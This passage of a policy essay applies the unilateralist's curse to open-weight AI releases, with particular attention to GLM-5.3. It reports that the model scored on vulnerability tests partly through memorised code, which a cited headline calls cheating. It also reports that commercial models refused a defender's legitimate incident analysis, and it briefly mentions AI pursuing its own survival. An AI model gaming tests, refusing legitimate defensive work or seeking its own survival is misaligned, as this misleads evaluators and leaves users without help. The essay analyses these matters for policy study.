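Anthropic also has conflicting interests. It admits in its report that a Chinese model anyone can download almost matches one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell freely, which does not help it market its own models. Other testers reached compatible results. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result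 for an open model, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical.

CAISI also has a stake in the comparison. After it tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, the US Commerce Secretary said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates". Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that CAISI had called American models cheaper after comparing a large DeepSeek model with one of OpenAI's small ones. CAISI's findings about ability may still be right, but it had some choice about what to compare. Epoch has no competing model to sell, and its estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is the longest of those above.

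Irregular also found a reason to doubt high scores in another test, which asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in public code. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same. ExploitBench uses known flaws too, so memory may have helped both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview there. Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results, because Anthropic's researchers also used the model to find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

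Two developers with models of similar ability thus made opposite decisions within about four months. No other case comes as close to the situation the unilateralist's curse describes. But their choices differed somewhat. In April, no developer other than Anthropic had announced such a model. By August, several closed models were at least as good, and defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to help repair flaws. Z.ai could reasonably have thought publishing was less dangerous by then.

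On Anthropic's tests, no earlier open model came near GLM-5.3, so its developer could not argue that similar open models already existed, as Mistral could for Large 4 and OpenAI could for gpt-oss. Releasing GLM-5.3 therefore added more to what people could download than those two releases did. This makes it better evidence that a developer either was optimistic about release or had a strong reason to release anyway.

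### Misuse that has already happened

There is less evidence of actual harm than of what models can do in tests. The best-established harm from releasing weights is still the sexual images that people make of others without consent, using altered image models. Criminals have also altered Llama 2 to write malicious code. The attacks that CrowdStrike linked to DeepSeek's model are harder to blame on the release of its weights, because hackers who used the model through a hosted service would not have needed them.

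Nobody seems to have compared the total harm from open models with the harm from closed ones, and counting known cases would be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude for hacking. Anthropic could detect this because it monitors the systems Claude runs on. A developer can't see what people do with weights they run on their own machines, so misuse of open models probably goes unnoticed more often.

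Zuckerberg and others find it reassuring that open models have not yet caused a catastrophe. This is some evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but little evidence against moderate ones. If open models of a certain ability carried a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, the probability of three years without one would be 0.95³, or 86%. Someone who initially thought annual risks of 5% and zero were equally likely should still give the 5% figure a probability of 46% after those three years. Models as capable as GLM-5.3 have been available for only a few months, too short a time to learn much from the absence of a catastrophe.

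The evidence is especially poor for biology, where Meta could not rule out serious danger from Muse Spark. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but this doesn't show how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon. The lags in the table above don't show this either, because most of them concern cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests.

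### What other experts believe

Surveys of AI researchers allow a comparison between some of the releasers' leaders and their peers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% nevertheless thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

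Many researchers consider such a catastrophe unlikely. LeCun and Mensch went much further. LeCun called the idea "complete B.S." and Mensch said that it meant nothing, which puts both at the optimistic end of the range. Zuckerberg is nearer the middle, since he worries about what a single self-improving system could do.

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) helps to explain these differences. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks: AI as a tool people can control, and AI as an agent they may be unable to control. Mensch's remark that AI is still software, which its operators can switch off, closely matches the first outlook. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that systems with very different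 goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival.

The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Their unfamiliarity could be a result of their optimism rather than its cause, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. LeCun has argued publicly with the people who developed these ideas, so lack of exposure doesn't explain his optimism.

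The questions in these surveys are also about AI in general. EleutherAI feared an AI catastrophe and still expected its releases to help, so we can't infer from a researcher's answer about extinction what they think about publishing a particular model's weights. Jonas Schuett and colleagues came closer to that question in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), where they asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed practices. On average, the experts agreed with all 50, including that developers should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe.

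That is weaker support for withholding weights than it may seem, because the researchers picked the experts rather than sampling at random, and most releasers could accept the rule as worded. OpenAI would say that it met the condition for gpt-oss, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta would keep an irresponsible release closed. Releasers disagree with their critics about how much safety is enough and who has to prove it. No survey seems to have asked a broad sample of researchers how much harm they expect from releasing a specific, current model. Without such a survey, nobody can say how far the average developer's estimate is from DeepSeek's or Meta's.

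The second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts prepared for publication in February 2026, also doesn't settle the matter. It lists drawbacks of open weights, such as that nobody can recall them once they are released and that misuse is harder to trace, alongside large benefits for research and for people with few resources. It doesn't recommend that developers either publish or withhold weights.

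The releasers mostly accept these facts but are optimistic about what will follow. Some, including Altman and DeepSeek's researchers, have publicly acknowledged the drawbacks.

Some of the releasers' earlier claims are out of date. In 2023 Nick Clegg dismissed fears about Llama 2 because the model was "quite stupid", a description that doesn't fit GLM-5.3. The claim that openness helps defenders has held up better. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused to help, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The vulnerabilities that defenders found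 with Mythos Preview are evidence for both views, because AI helped the defenders but the model's weights weren't published.

### When withholding delays the wrong people

Another common defence is that serious attackers would get a similar model anyway. EleutherAI said so about GPT-3, and Zuckerberg said so about China. Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk framework takes into account what attackers can already do without a release. Commey extends this by asking how long different people would have to wait for a substitute if a developer withheld its model.

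The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, build their own model or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to download. Defenders include thousands of software maintainers and organisations, many of them with little money. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is then

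e^(−λt)

A release gives everybody the model at once, so this is also the share of the model's usefulness that the release adds for that group at time t. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. For opportunistic attackers, Commey considers a rate near zero. The results after one year are as follows.

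| Group | Would have a substitute anyway | Added by release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, releasing it helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, as the releasers say, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. The case for release then depends on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do, which EleutherAI could only guess.

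Release could help attackers more than defenders if attackers gained five times as much from each use of the model, even though they would have found a substitute sooner. And if defenders instead found substitutes quickly, withholding the model would delay attackers more than defenders.

To compare whole policies, Commey adds the general benefits of access, the harm from opportunistic misuse and a one-time penalty for being unable to recall the weights. The four policies are keeping the model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Publishing with safeguards can be sensible even though sophisticated attackers will remove them, because the safeguards may still deter casual attackers.

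In Commey's main example, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 21 months and then publish the weights. Publishing immediately with safeguards is only slightly worse, keeping control of the weights is clearly worse, and publishing with almost no safeguards is worst. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing immediately with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping control in 18%, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7%.

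These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, control comes out best 32% of the time, almost as often as safeguarded release, and with narrower ones 8% of the time. The inputs are illustrative, and Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long real attackers need to find a substitute. Commey wrote the paper alone, with the help of AI tools, and it is mainly useful for showing which facts matter. It shows that someone with ordinary values and reasonable assumptions could favour release, though it does not vindicate the releasers in general.

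The model can also be used to examine Z.ai's delay. Suppose that selected defenders install protection at an average rate μ, that attackers find a substitute at the rate λ, and that the developer publishes after τ years. The probability that a typical defender is protected before attackers get the model by either route is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's example, μ is 2.5, so protection takes about five months on average. An eleven-day head start like Z.ai's would then be long enough only 7% of the time, and a four-month one about half the time. If defenders needed only a week on average, eleven days would be enough in 78% of cases. Z.ai's delay was therefore useful mainly to organisations that could act within days, and would have left Papadatos's hospital unprotected.

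Commey treats the rate at which attackers find substitutes as given. That is reasonable for one developer making one decision, but the rate depends partly on competitors' releases. If those releases accounted for half of the sophisticated attackers' rate of 0.95, and every developer stopped publishing weights, the share of these attackers with a substitute after a year would fall from 61% to 38%. Each releaser can truthfully say that attackers will soon get a similar model, but this is partly because other releasers are about to publish one.

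### The releasers against the four tests

The table shows what is known about each developer. Some entries are "unknown" because the developer has never faced the situation or has not said enough publicly.

| Developer | States a lower risk than its peers? | Withholds when its own estimate rises? | Keeps releasing when it is costly? | Other choices fit its stated value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2's creators | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: let others build on the model |
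| EleutherAI | Yes, about release; no, about AI in general | Promised to, but only for a vastly larger model | Unknown: release was never costly | Yes: published data and code |
| Meta | Yes | Yes for Voicebox; Muse Spark is unclear | No: closed its best models | Partly: licence limits competitors |
| Mistral | Yes | No for Large 4, but limits access to a hacking version | No: closed its 2024 flagship | Partly: hosts need permission |
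| DeepSeek | Says little | No sign of it | Unknown | Mostly: free licence, but not fully reproducible |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unclear: latest closure also suited its business | No: closed its best models | Partly: publishes other models |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Perhaps: weakened its next model's cyber skills | Unknown | Unclear: larger hosts need an agreement |
| Z.ai | No: admits clear risks | Partly: delayed GLM-5.3 | Unknown | Mostly: few licence limits |
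| OpenAI | Yes, for gpt-oss | Unclear: later closures also suited its business | No: kept stronger models closed | Partly: free licence, but no training data |

None of these developers has clearly accepted its peers' estimate of a serious harm and published the weights anyway. Z.ai comes closest. It described the danger of GLM-5.3 in terms that Anthropic might have used, and released the model eleven days later. But Z.ai may have expected the benefits to defenders to outweigh that danger, in which case it was still optimistic about the effects of the release. It is also a start-up that gains from attention. Its brief statement doesn't give enough detail to tell these explanations apart.

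The column on cost has no clear "yes". Meta, Mistral and Alibaba all stopped publishing their best models when they had something valuable to sell, and OpenAI has not published its best model since GPT-2. For the other developers, release has mostly cost little or even been profitable. DeepSeek, which now has outside investors, is the most likely to show whether a developer will keep releasing its best models when doing so costs it money.

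The developers differ most in how they address risk publicly. LeCun and Mensch dismissed the largest dangers, while EleutherAI and Zuckerberg argued at length that release would reduce them. OpenAI published its measurements with the weights, and Z.ai published test scores, so outsiders could check some of their claims. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have said too little for anyone to compare their estimates with those of other developers.

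## What the principle of conformity asks, and whose judgement counts

A developer that follows the principle of conformity must become less likely to publish weights that its peers would withhold. Bostrom and colleagues write that it can do this by sharing evidence with its peers before it decides, discounting its own estimate, or going along with the group while continuing to disagree. What the developer must do in practice depends heavily on who counts as a peer.

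### Sharing evidence before the decision

Sharing evidence is the most attractive of the three because it improves everyone's estimate. Suppose four developers face the release in the main example, whose true value is −1. If they pool what they know and act on the average of their estimates, the typical error halves, and the chance of a wrongful release falls from 49.9% to 2.3%.

Some releasers have partly followed the principle. Leahy discussed his copy of GPT-2 with OpenAI, OpenAI showed its gpt-oss study to outside reviewers, and Z.ai let security partners try GLM-5.3 early. But neither OpenAI nor Z.ai is known to have asked its rivals whether it should publish.

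Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why sharing may fail. It takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. AI developers can largely avoid this last problem by showing each other test results without handing over the weights. Competition is a bigger obstacle for them. Rivals would learn from the test results how good an unreleased model is, and companies that jointly decide to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

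The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute, an American think tank, proposes that Congress grant this on the condition that the laboratories regularly publish capable open-weight models, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. These evaluations would give everyone the same evidence about a model, but a fixed schedule might put pressure on the evaluators to pass it.

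Developers may also disagree about the same evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational agents cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. But AI developers start from different assumptions. Mensch and Amodei, for example, had very different views of AI's dangers before either saw a test of GLM-5.3.

### Discounting a favourable estimate

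A developer can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to release makes a difference only if all the others withhold. It should therefore judge the value of releasing on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it, much as a sensible bidder at an auction judges the value of an item on the assumption that everyone else has bid less.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the allowance should be under some strong assumptions. The agents' errors and the true values of possible initiatives both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent, and the true values have a mean of zero, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. Every agent knows all this, how many other agents there are, and that they are using the same rule. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above zero. Two agents should each act only on an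 estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1.

The figure of 0.54 comes from combining two pieces of evidence. Under these assumptions, half of any estimate is error on average, so an estimate of 0.54 by itself suggests a true value of 0.27. If the other agent has held back, its estimate must have been below 0.54, which lowers the expected value to exactly zero. Three other agents holding back would be stronger evidence of a low value, so the estimate would have to be higher for the expected value to reach zero.

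Nobody has measured the benefits and harms of a real release in these units, so no developer can look up the right threshold. The threshold also depends on why the others are holding back. If the second agent would have withheld whatever it thought, its decision carries no information, and the threshold returns to zero. If the second agent makes no allowance for the curse and would have acted on any positive estimate, its restraint is stronger evidence against acting than before, and the threshold rises to 0.84.

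Most developers that withhold weights earn money by selling access to their models, so their restraint is weak evidence that they expect release to do harm. A releaser should therefore discount its own judgement only modestly. It should take more notice when a developer that normally publishes its models withholds one.

### Deferring in action

The last way to conform doesn't require the developer to change its opinion. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". AI21 did this in 2019, when it followed OpenAI's lead even though it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news.

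Many rules of deference would remove the curse. The paper's deliberately silly example is letting the tallest agent decide for everyone. The tallest agent is no more optimistic than the others on average, so the group is no longer biased towards acting, but it is fully exposed to that agent's mistakes. A majority vote protects better against mistakes. The table compares these rules for four developers whose errors are independent.

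| What the four developers do | Harmful release goes ahead (V* = −1) | Beneficial release fails to happen (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| One, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote, with a tie counting as no | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| They pool evidence and act on the average | 2.3% | 2.3% |

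Every remedy blocks some good releases, but pooling evidence works best overall. A vote loses some information because it ignores how strongly each developer holds its view.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three plausible norms: defer to existing institutions, hold a majority vote and accept the result, or act only if you think a majority would vote in favour.

### Deferring to governments

Under the norm about institutions, agents should defer to laws or customs only if the unilateralist's curse would disappear once everyone did so. Deferring to American policy wouldn't remove the curse, because that policy leaves the decision to the developer.

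Under President Biden, an executive order required testing before release for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including open ones, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instead describes the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer", and asks agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, partly because of their "geostrategic value".

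In June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It also rules out using the scheme to require a licence to release a model.

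Even this voluntary check leaves out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The White House had not published the policy. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua based on American media, adds that open models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. In November a White House official described the administration's policy on open-weight models as "strong support", according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* in The Straits Times.

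As a result, only developers that can withdraw their models are offered a second opinion. The best defence of the exemption is that open models were less capable than the leading closed ones. But that gap can close quickly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within three weeks of the report.

The tougher measures that American officials and politicians have considered against Chinese models concern who uses them. bdnews24's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies list on their websites the Chinese models they use. Two House committee chairs want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. Neither measure would stop DeepSeek from publishing a model or a criminal from downloading it.

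The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a real check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if the model is open. The exemptions for less risky open models are also narrower than they sound. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires services with very many users to get extra permission. A licence like Llama 2's would therefore not qualify. The Act still leaves the developer to make the first judgement, but the Commission will at least know about the model. China's draft export controls could go further and give the state a veto over some releases.

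Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national law can recreate the curse between nations, because the government with the most favourable view of an initiative is most likely to allow it. This applies strongly to weights, because anyone in the world can download them once one country has allowed their release. If three governments with independent errors each decided whether to permit the release in the main example, at least one would wrongly permit it 40.4% of the time. That is lower than the 82.2% for ten developers, but much higher than the 15.9% for a single decision-maker.

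Governments also have national interests. Fortune (2026) noted that in July Xi used much the same language about openness as American companies. When rival governments both promote open models, they may simply be competing for influence. If so, their agreement is poor evidence that the releases are safe.

Where no adequate institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines. AI developers could agree not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability until they had settled on common tests. The agreement would have to include the Chinese developers, which now publish most of the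 strongest open models.

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei called for governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He accepts that this would work only if China took part, and thinks China might, since it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI. Anthropic would gain if its competitors' open models failed such tests, but its own models would have to pass them too. Even if all models took the same tests, people could still disagree about how much harm to accept for the benefits of openness.

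### Holding a vote, or imagining one

Under the second norm, a developer would call for a majority vote among everyone who could make the release and then accept the result. The outcome depends on the voter in the middle, so a single very optimistic developer has no special influence. No group of AI developers seems to have held such a vote.

One difficulty is that a vote against release would require only releasers to change their plans, because closed developers were going to withhold their models anyway. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a nation wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They think it might be fair to exclude that nation, since it isn't willing to make the sacrifice it asks of others. By the same argument, a developer that had promised never to close its models, as Liang did in 2024, might lose its vote.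 That might be fair, but excluding DeepSeek wouldn't stop it from publishing.

Under the third norm, a developer releases a model only if it judges that a majority of those able to release it would be in favour. No one has to organise a vote. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so the norm wouldn't prevent every mistaken release. It would still help if the most optimistic developers realised that they were unusually optimistic.

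### The open letter of July 2026

A developer trying to predict such a vote might look at Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Mistral signed that July. The letter asks American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

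Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta was beginning to sell access to Muse Spark that month. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Meta, Mistral, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and AI21. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, which is unsurprising for a letter about American leadership. Anthropic is not on it either, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

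The letter is weak evidence that the releasers would easily win a vote, because it is about whether the government should restrict open models in general. A developer could oppose restrictions and still think that publishing a particular model would be a mistake. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while keeping their own best models closed. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither joined the alliance that Nvidia formed three days later to develop open tools for AI security.

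Anthropic's position is also closer to the signatories' than its absence from the letter suggests. In his statement, Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated banning open models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the letter that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants to answer such questions by testing.

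Many signatories also have a financial interest in open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Most of the other signatories build products on AI models or host them, so they gain from cheap models. The norm, however, depends on what developers would vote for if they cared only about the common good.

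### Are the releasers still outliers?

Gokaslan and Cohen were clearly outliers when they published their copy of GPT-2 in 2019. Whether developers who release weights are outliers in 2026 depends on what they are being compared on.

They agree with a large majority of the industry that governments should let developers publish weights. They are also not unusual in publishing models several months behind the frontier, since Meta, Mistral and four well-known Chinese companies have all done so.

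Publishing a model that is well ahead of every other open one is still unusual. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, several developers had models at least as good, but none had published the weights. Z.ai was alone in what it did, but it might not have been alone in a vote on what would be best for everyone, because the others had commercial reasons to withhold. Following the principle of conformity would therefore have required a good deal of Z.ai, and much less of Mistral in October, when stronger open models than Large 4 already existed.

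### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues mostly assume that the voters are the agents able to undertake the initiative. They admit that this choice can be questioned, and leave the question open. One practical advantage is that these agents are often easy to identify. For a model like GLM-5.3, they would be the few companies that had trained a comparable model.

The paper also gives a reason to distrust such a group. Some people can't undertake an initiative because they decided it was a bad idea and stopped developing the means. If only those able to act can vote, these people have no say, and the result favours those who chose to become capable.

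This problem is smaller for the release of weights than for many other initiatives, because any company that trains a model is able to publish it, including companies that never intend to. Anthropic would have a vote, but people who thought that nobody should build such models would not, and they are probably more worried about release than the average developer. The cost of training may bias the group in the opposite direction, against release, because companies that can afford it often pay for it by selling access to closed models.

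Independent experts would have less money at stake. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include everyone whose ability to evaluate the initiative passes some threshold. A panel like the one that Schuett and colleagues surveyed would probably want evidence of safety before each release. But someone has to set the threshold, and judging by Field's survey, requiring knowledge of AI safety ideas would exclude many of the optimists and might settle the result in advance.

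The case for including everyone affected is moral as well as practical. In the paper's example, two of three capable agents favour an initiative, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. The initiative would go ahead if only the three agents voted. Model weights can affect people in every country, including many who have no say in any AI company or in the American or Chinese government. Some would gain a free model that they could adapt to their own language, and others would be victims of fraud or fake sexual images.

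No poll seems to have asked the general public whether developers should publish the weights of models as capable as today's. The signatories of the July letter don't represent everyone affected, because businesses that want cheap models are well represented among them and victims of misuse are not. The companies' own staff may also disagree, since a company's signature doesn't show what its researchers think. Axios reported that in the same week, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies petitioned the American government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, though someone could consistently support both the letter and the petition.

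A developer can't wait for philosophers to settle which group's judgement should count, but it can ask how each of these groups would probably vote on releasing its model. If all of them would favour release, the principle gives the developer little reason to hold back. If they would disagree, or if the developer can't tell how they would vote, it has a reason to wait and gather more evidence, because it can still publish the weights later.

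### Where the curse matters most

Armstrong, who accepts the theory, doubts that people need to apply the principle everywhere, because society already has institutions that catch many mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to find them. Entrepreneurs often pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and the economy benefits from the few that succeed.

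He thinks the curse matters most for tail risks, in areas with little regulation, and for new technologies. In 2016 he wrote that future AI would meet all three conditions, though the AI of the time did not. Open-weight models now fit his description fairly well. The worst outcomes are rare and hard to estimate, the technology is new, and in the United States open models face less government scrutiny than closed ones.

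Armstrong also suggests that large technology companies need to take more care than small ones, because they can spread a harmful product so widely that regulators may be unable to remove it. Regulators can more easily correct a small company's mistake later. This distinction fails for weights, because once a start-up such as Z.ai has published a model, no regulator can withdraw the copies and no later stage of testing can catch what the company missed.

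## Whether the reasons given for release excuse a developer from conforming

Developers who release model weights give five main reasons: openness is safer, closed development concentrates power, science should be open, others will publish anyway, and their own country will benefit. Any of these may be a good reason to release a model, but a developer needs more than these to justify overriding peers who know the same reasons and would still withhold it.

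### Openness is safer

This argument's two premises are that outsiders who can examine a model will find and fix its flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories of Microsoft's open letter support the first premise by pointing to open-source software, where they think transparency has proved more secure than secrecy.

The best concrete evidence for the second is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model on the company's own machines kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials private. Hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, had refused much of the work. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on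 hosted models. A closed developer could give vetted defenders a version that refuses less, though they would still have to send the developer their data.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks because an attacker running a model has no reason to install a safer version. A model that helps with attacks harms somebody else, whereas a flaw in ordinary software usually harms the person running it, who therefore wants the repair.

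Whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on the danger. In Commey's model, release adds more to defenders' abilities after t years than to those of sophisticated attackers if

q_D / q_S > e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t)

where q_D and q_S measure how useful the model is to a defender and to a sophisticated attacker, and λ_D and λ_S are the rates at which they would find substitutes. With the rates in Commey's main example, the model must be at least 78% as useful to defenders as to attackers after one year. It might well be in cybersecurity, where much the same skill serves to exploit a flaw or to repair it. Amodei's point about biology, in his statement for Anthropic, amounts to saying that the ratio there could be far lower. The condition also leaves out opportunistic attackers, who gain the most from a release.

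The claim that openness is safer is a factual one, so it doesn't exempt a developer from conforming. The unilateralist's curse affects such estimates, since the developer that releases its weights is likely to be the one that rates the safety benefits highest. Under the assumptions used earlier for two agents, an agent whose estimate is 0.8 should expect a true value of 0.4 based on that estimate alone, and about 0.1 after allowing for the other agent's decision to hold back. The allowance should be smaller if the other agent held back to protect its sales, but a belief in openness doesn't remove it. The Hugging Face case can't explain why one developer views release more favourably than the rest, since they have all read about it.

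A developer that releases weights might reply that it doesn't need to be right about defenders, because the best closed models are ahead of open ones and this provides a margin of safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts that lead at about six months, which would leave time to notice a danger and prepare for it. This is a reasonable defence of releasing models that trail the frontier, but it can't justify releasing a frontier model, because it depends on other developers keeping their best models closed.

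### Closed development concentrates power

If developers withhold their best models, a few companies will control a technology that everyone else depends on. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism". The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, worries about the state as well as companies, and thinks open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

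This reason again rests partly on an estimate of how likely the companies are to abuse their position and how much a release would weaken it. But it is also an objection to the principle of conformity itself. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many leaders of closed laboratories are thoughtful people but objects that they "assumed the decision was theirs to make". If he is right, asking a releaser to defer to them gives them still more power.

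Bostrom and colleagues discussed this problem in the 2013 version of their paper. They imagined a criminal cartel that any of its bosses could destroy by withdrawing. If each boss followed the principle, none would leave merely because he thought it best, and the cartel would last longer. Society would be better off if the bosses found it harder to cooperate. More generally, the principle helps powerful groups act together, which is bad if they already have too much power. The 2016 version omits both the cartel example and the broader argument.

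An agreement among leading AI developers to withhold weights could be a safety measure, a way to keep prices up, or both. A developer that broke it would resemble the boss who leaves the cartel. The comparison is imperfect because closed developers still compete for customers, and because withholding weights might make outsiders safer, whereas people outside a cartel gain nothing when its members keep to their agreement.

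The 2013 paper proposes changing who counts as a peer. A releaser that distrusts the other developers can ask what a wider group would want, including the people who would live with the consequences. This answers Konwinski's complaint without leaving the decision to the releaser. His complaint applies to releasers too, since a company that publishes a dangerous model has also assumed that the decision was its own.

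Release may also disperse less power than its supporters expect. *Beyond Release (2025)* distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it, which requires computing infrastructure and technical skill. Most people could not run Mistral's Large 4, for example, and would have to rent it from a host. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi suggests that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Some of the power that developers give up may therefore go to whoever owns or makes the computers.

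People who can't run the weights themselves can still benefit from their release. If several hosts offer the same model, no single company can cut users off or change the model without their consent. Restrictive licences like Large 4's remove much of this advantage. The argument about power is strongest for a capable model that many hosts can offer freely, so a developer that relies on this argument should want a licence that lets them do so.

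### Science is open

Science depends on people being able to check and extend each other's work. Researchers use open models heavily. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* cites an August 2026 study which found that, among the year's research papers that used a single family of models, 44% used an open one.

Scientists have nevertheless accepted limits on openness. The microbiologists who paused their recombinant DNA research in 1974 gave up some months of work but kept the norm of open research.

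Scientific journals later accepted a limit on publication itself. In 2001 one team reported that adding a gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, let it overcome the defenses of normally resistant mice. The following year another team made poliovirus chemically, without a natural virus to copy. Some people feared these papers would help others make biological weapons. A group of journals then agreed to screen papers for results that were especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice before publishing them. The agreement wasn't legally binding, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have reduced the curse. Without it, a researcher whose paper one journal rejected as too dangerous could have kept submitting it to others until one accepted it.

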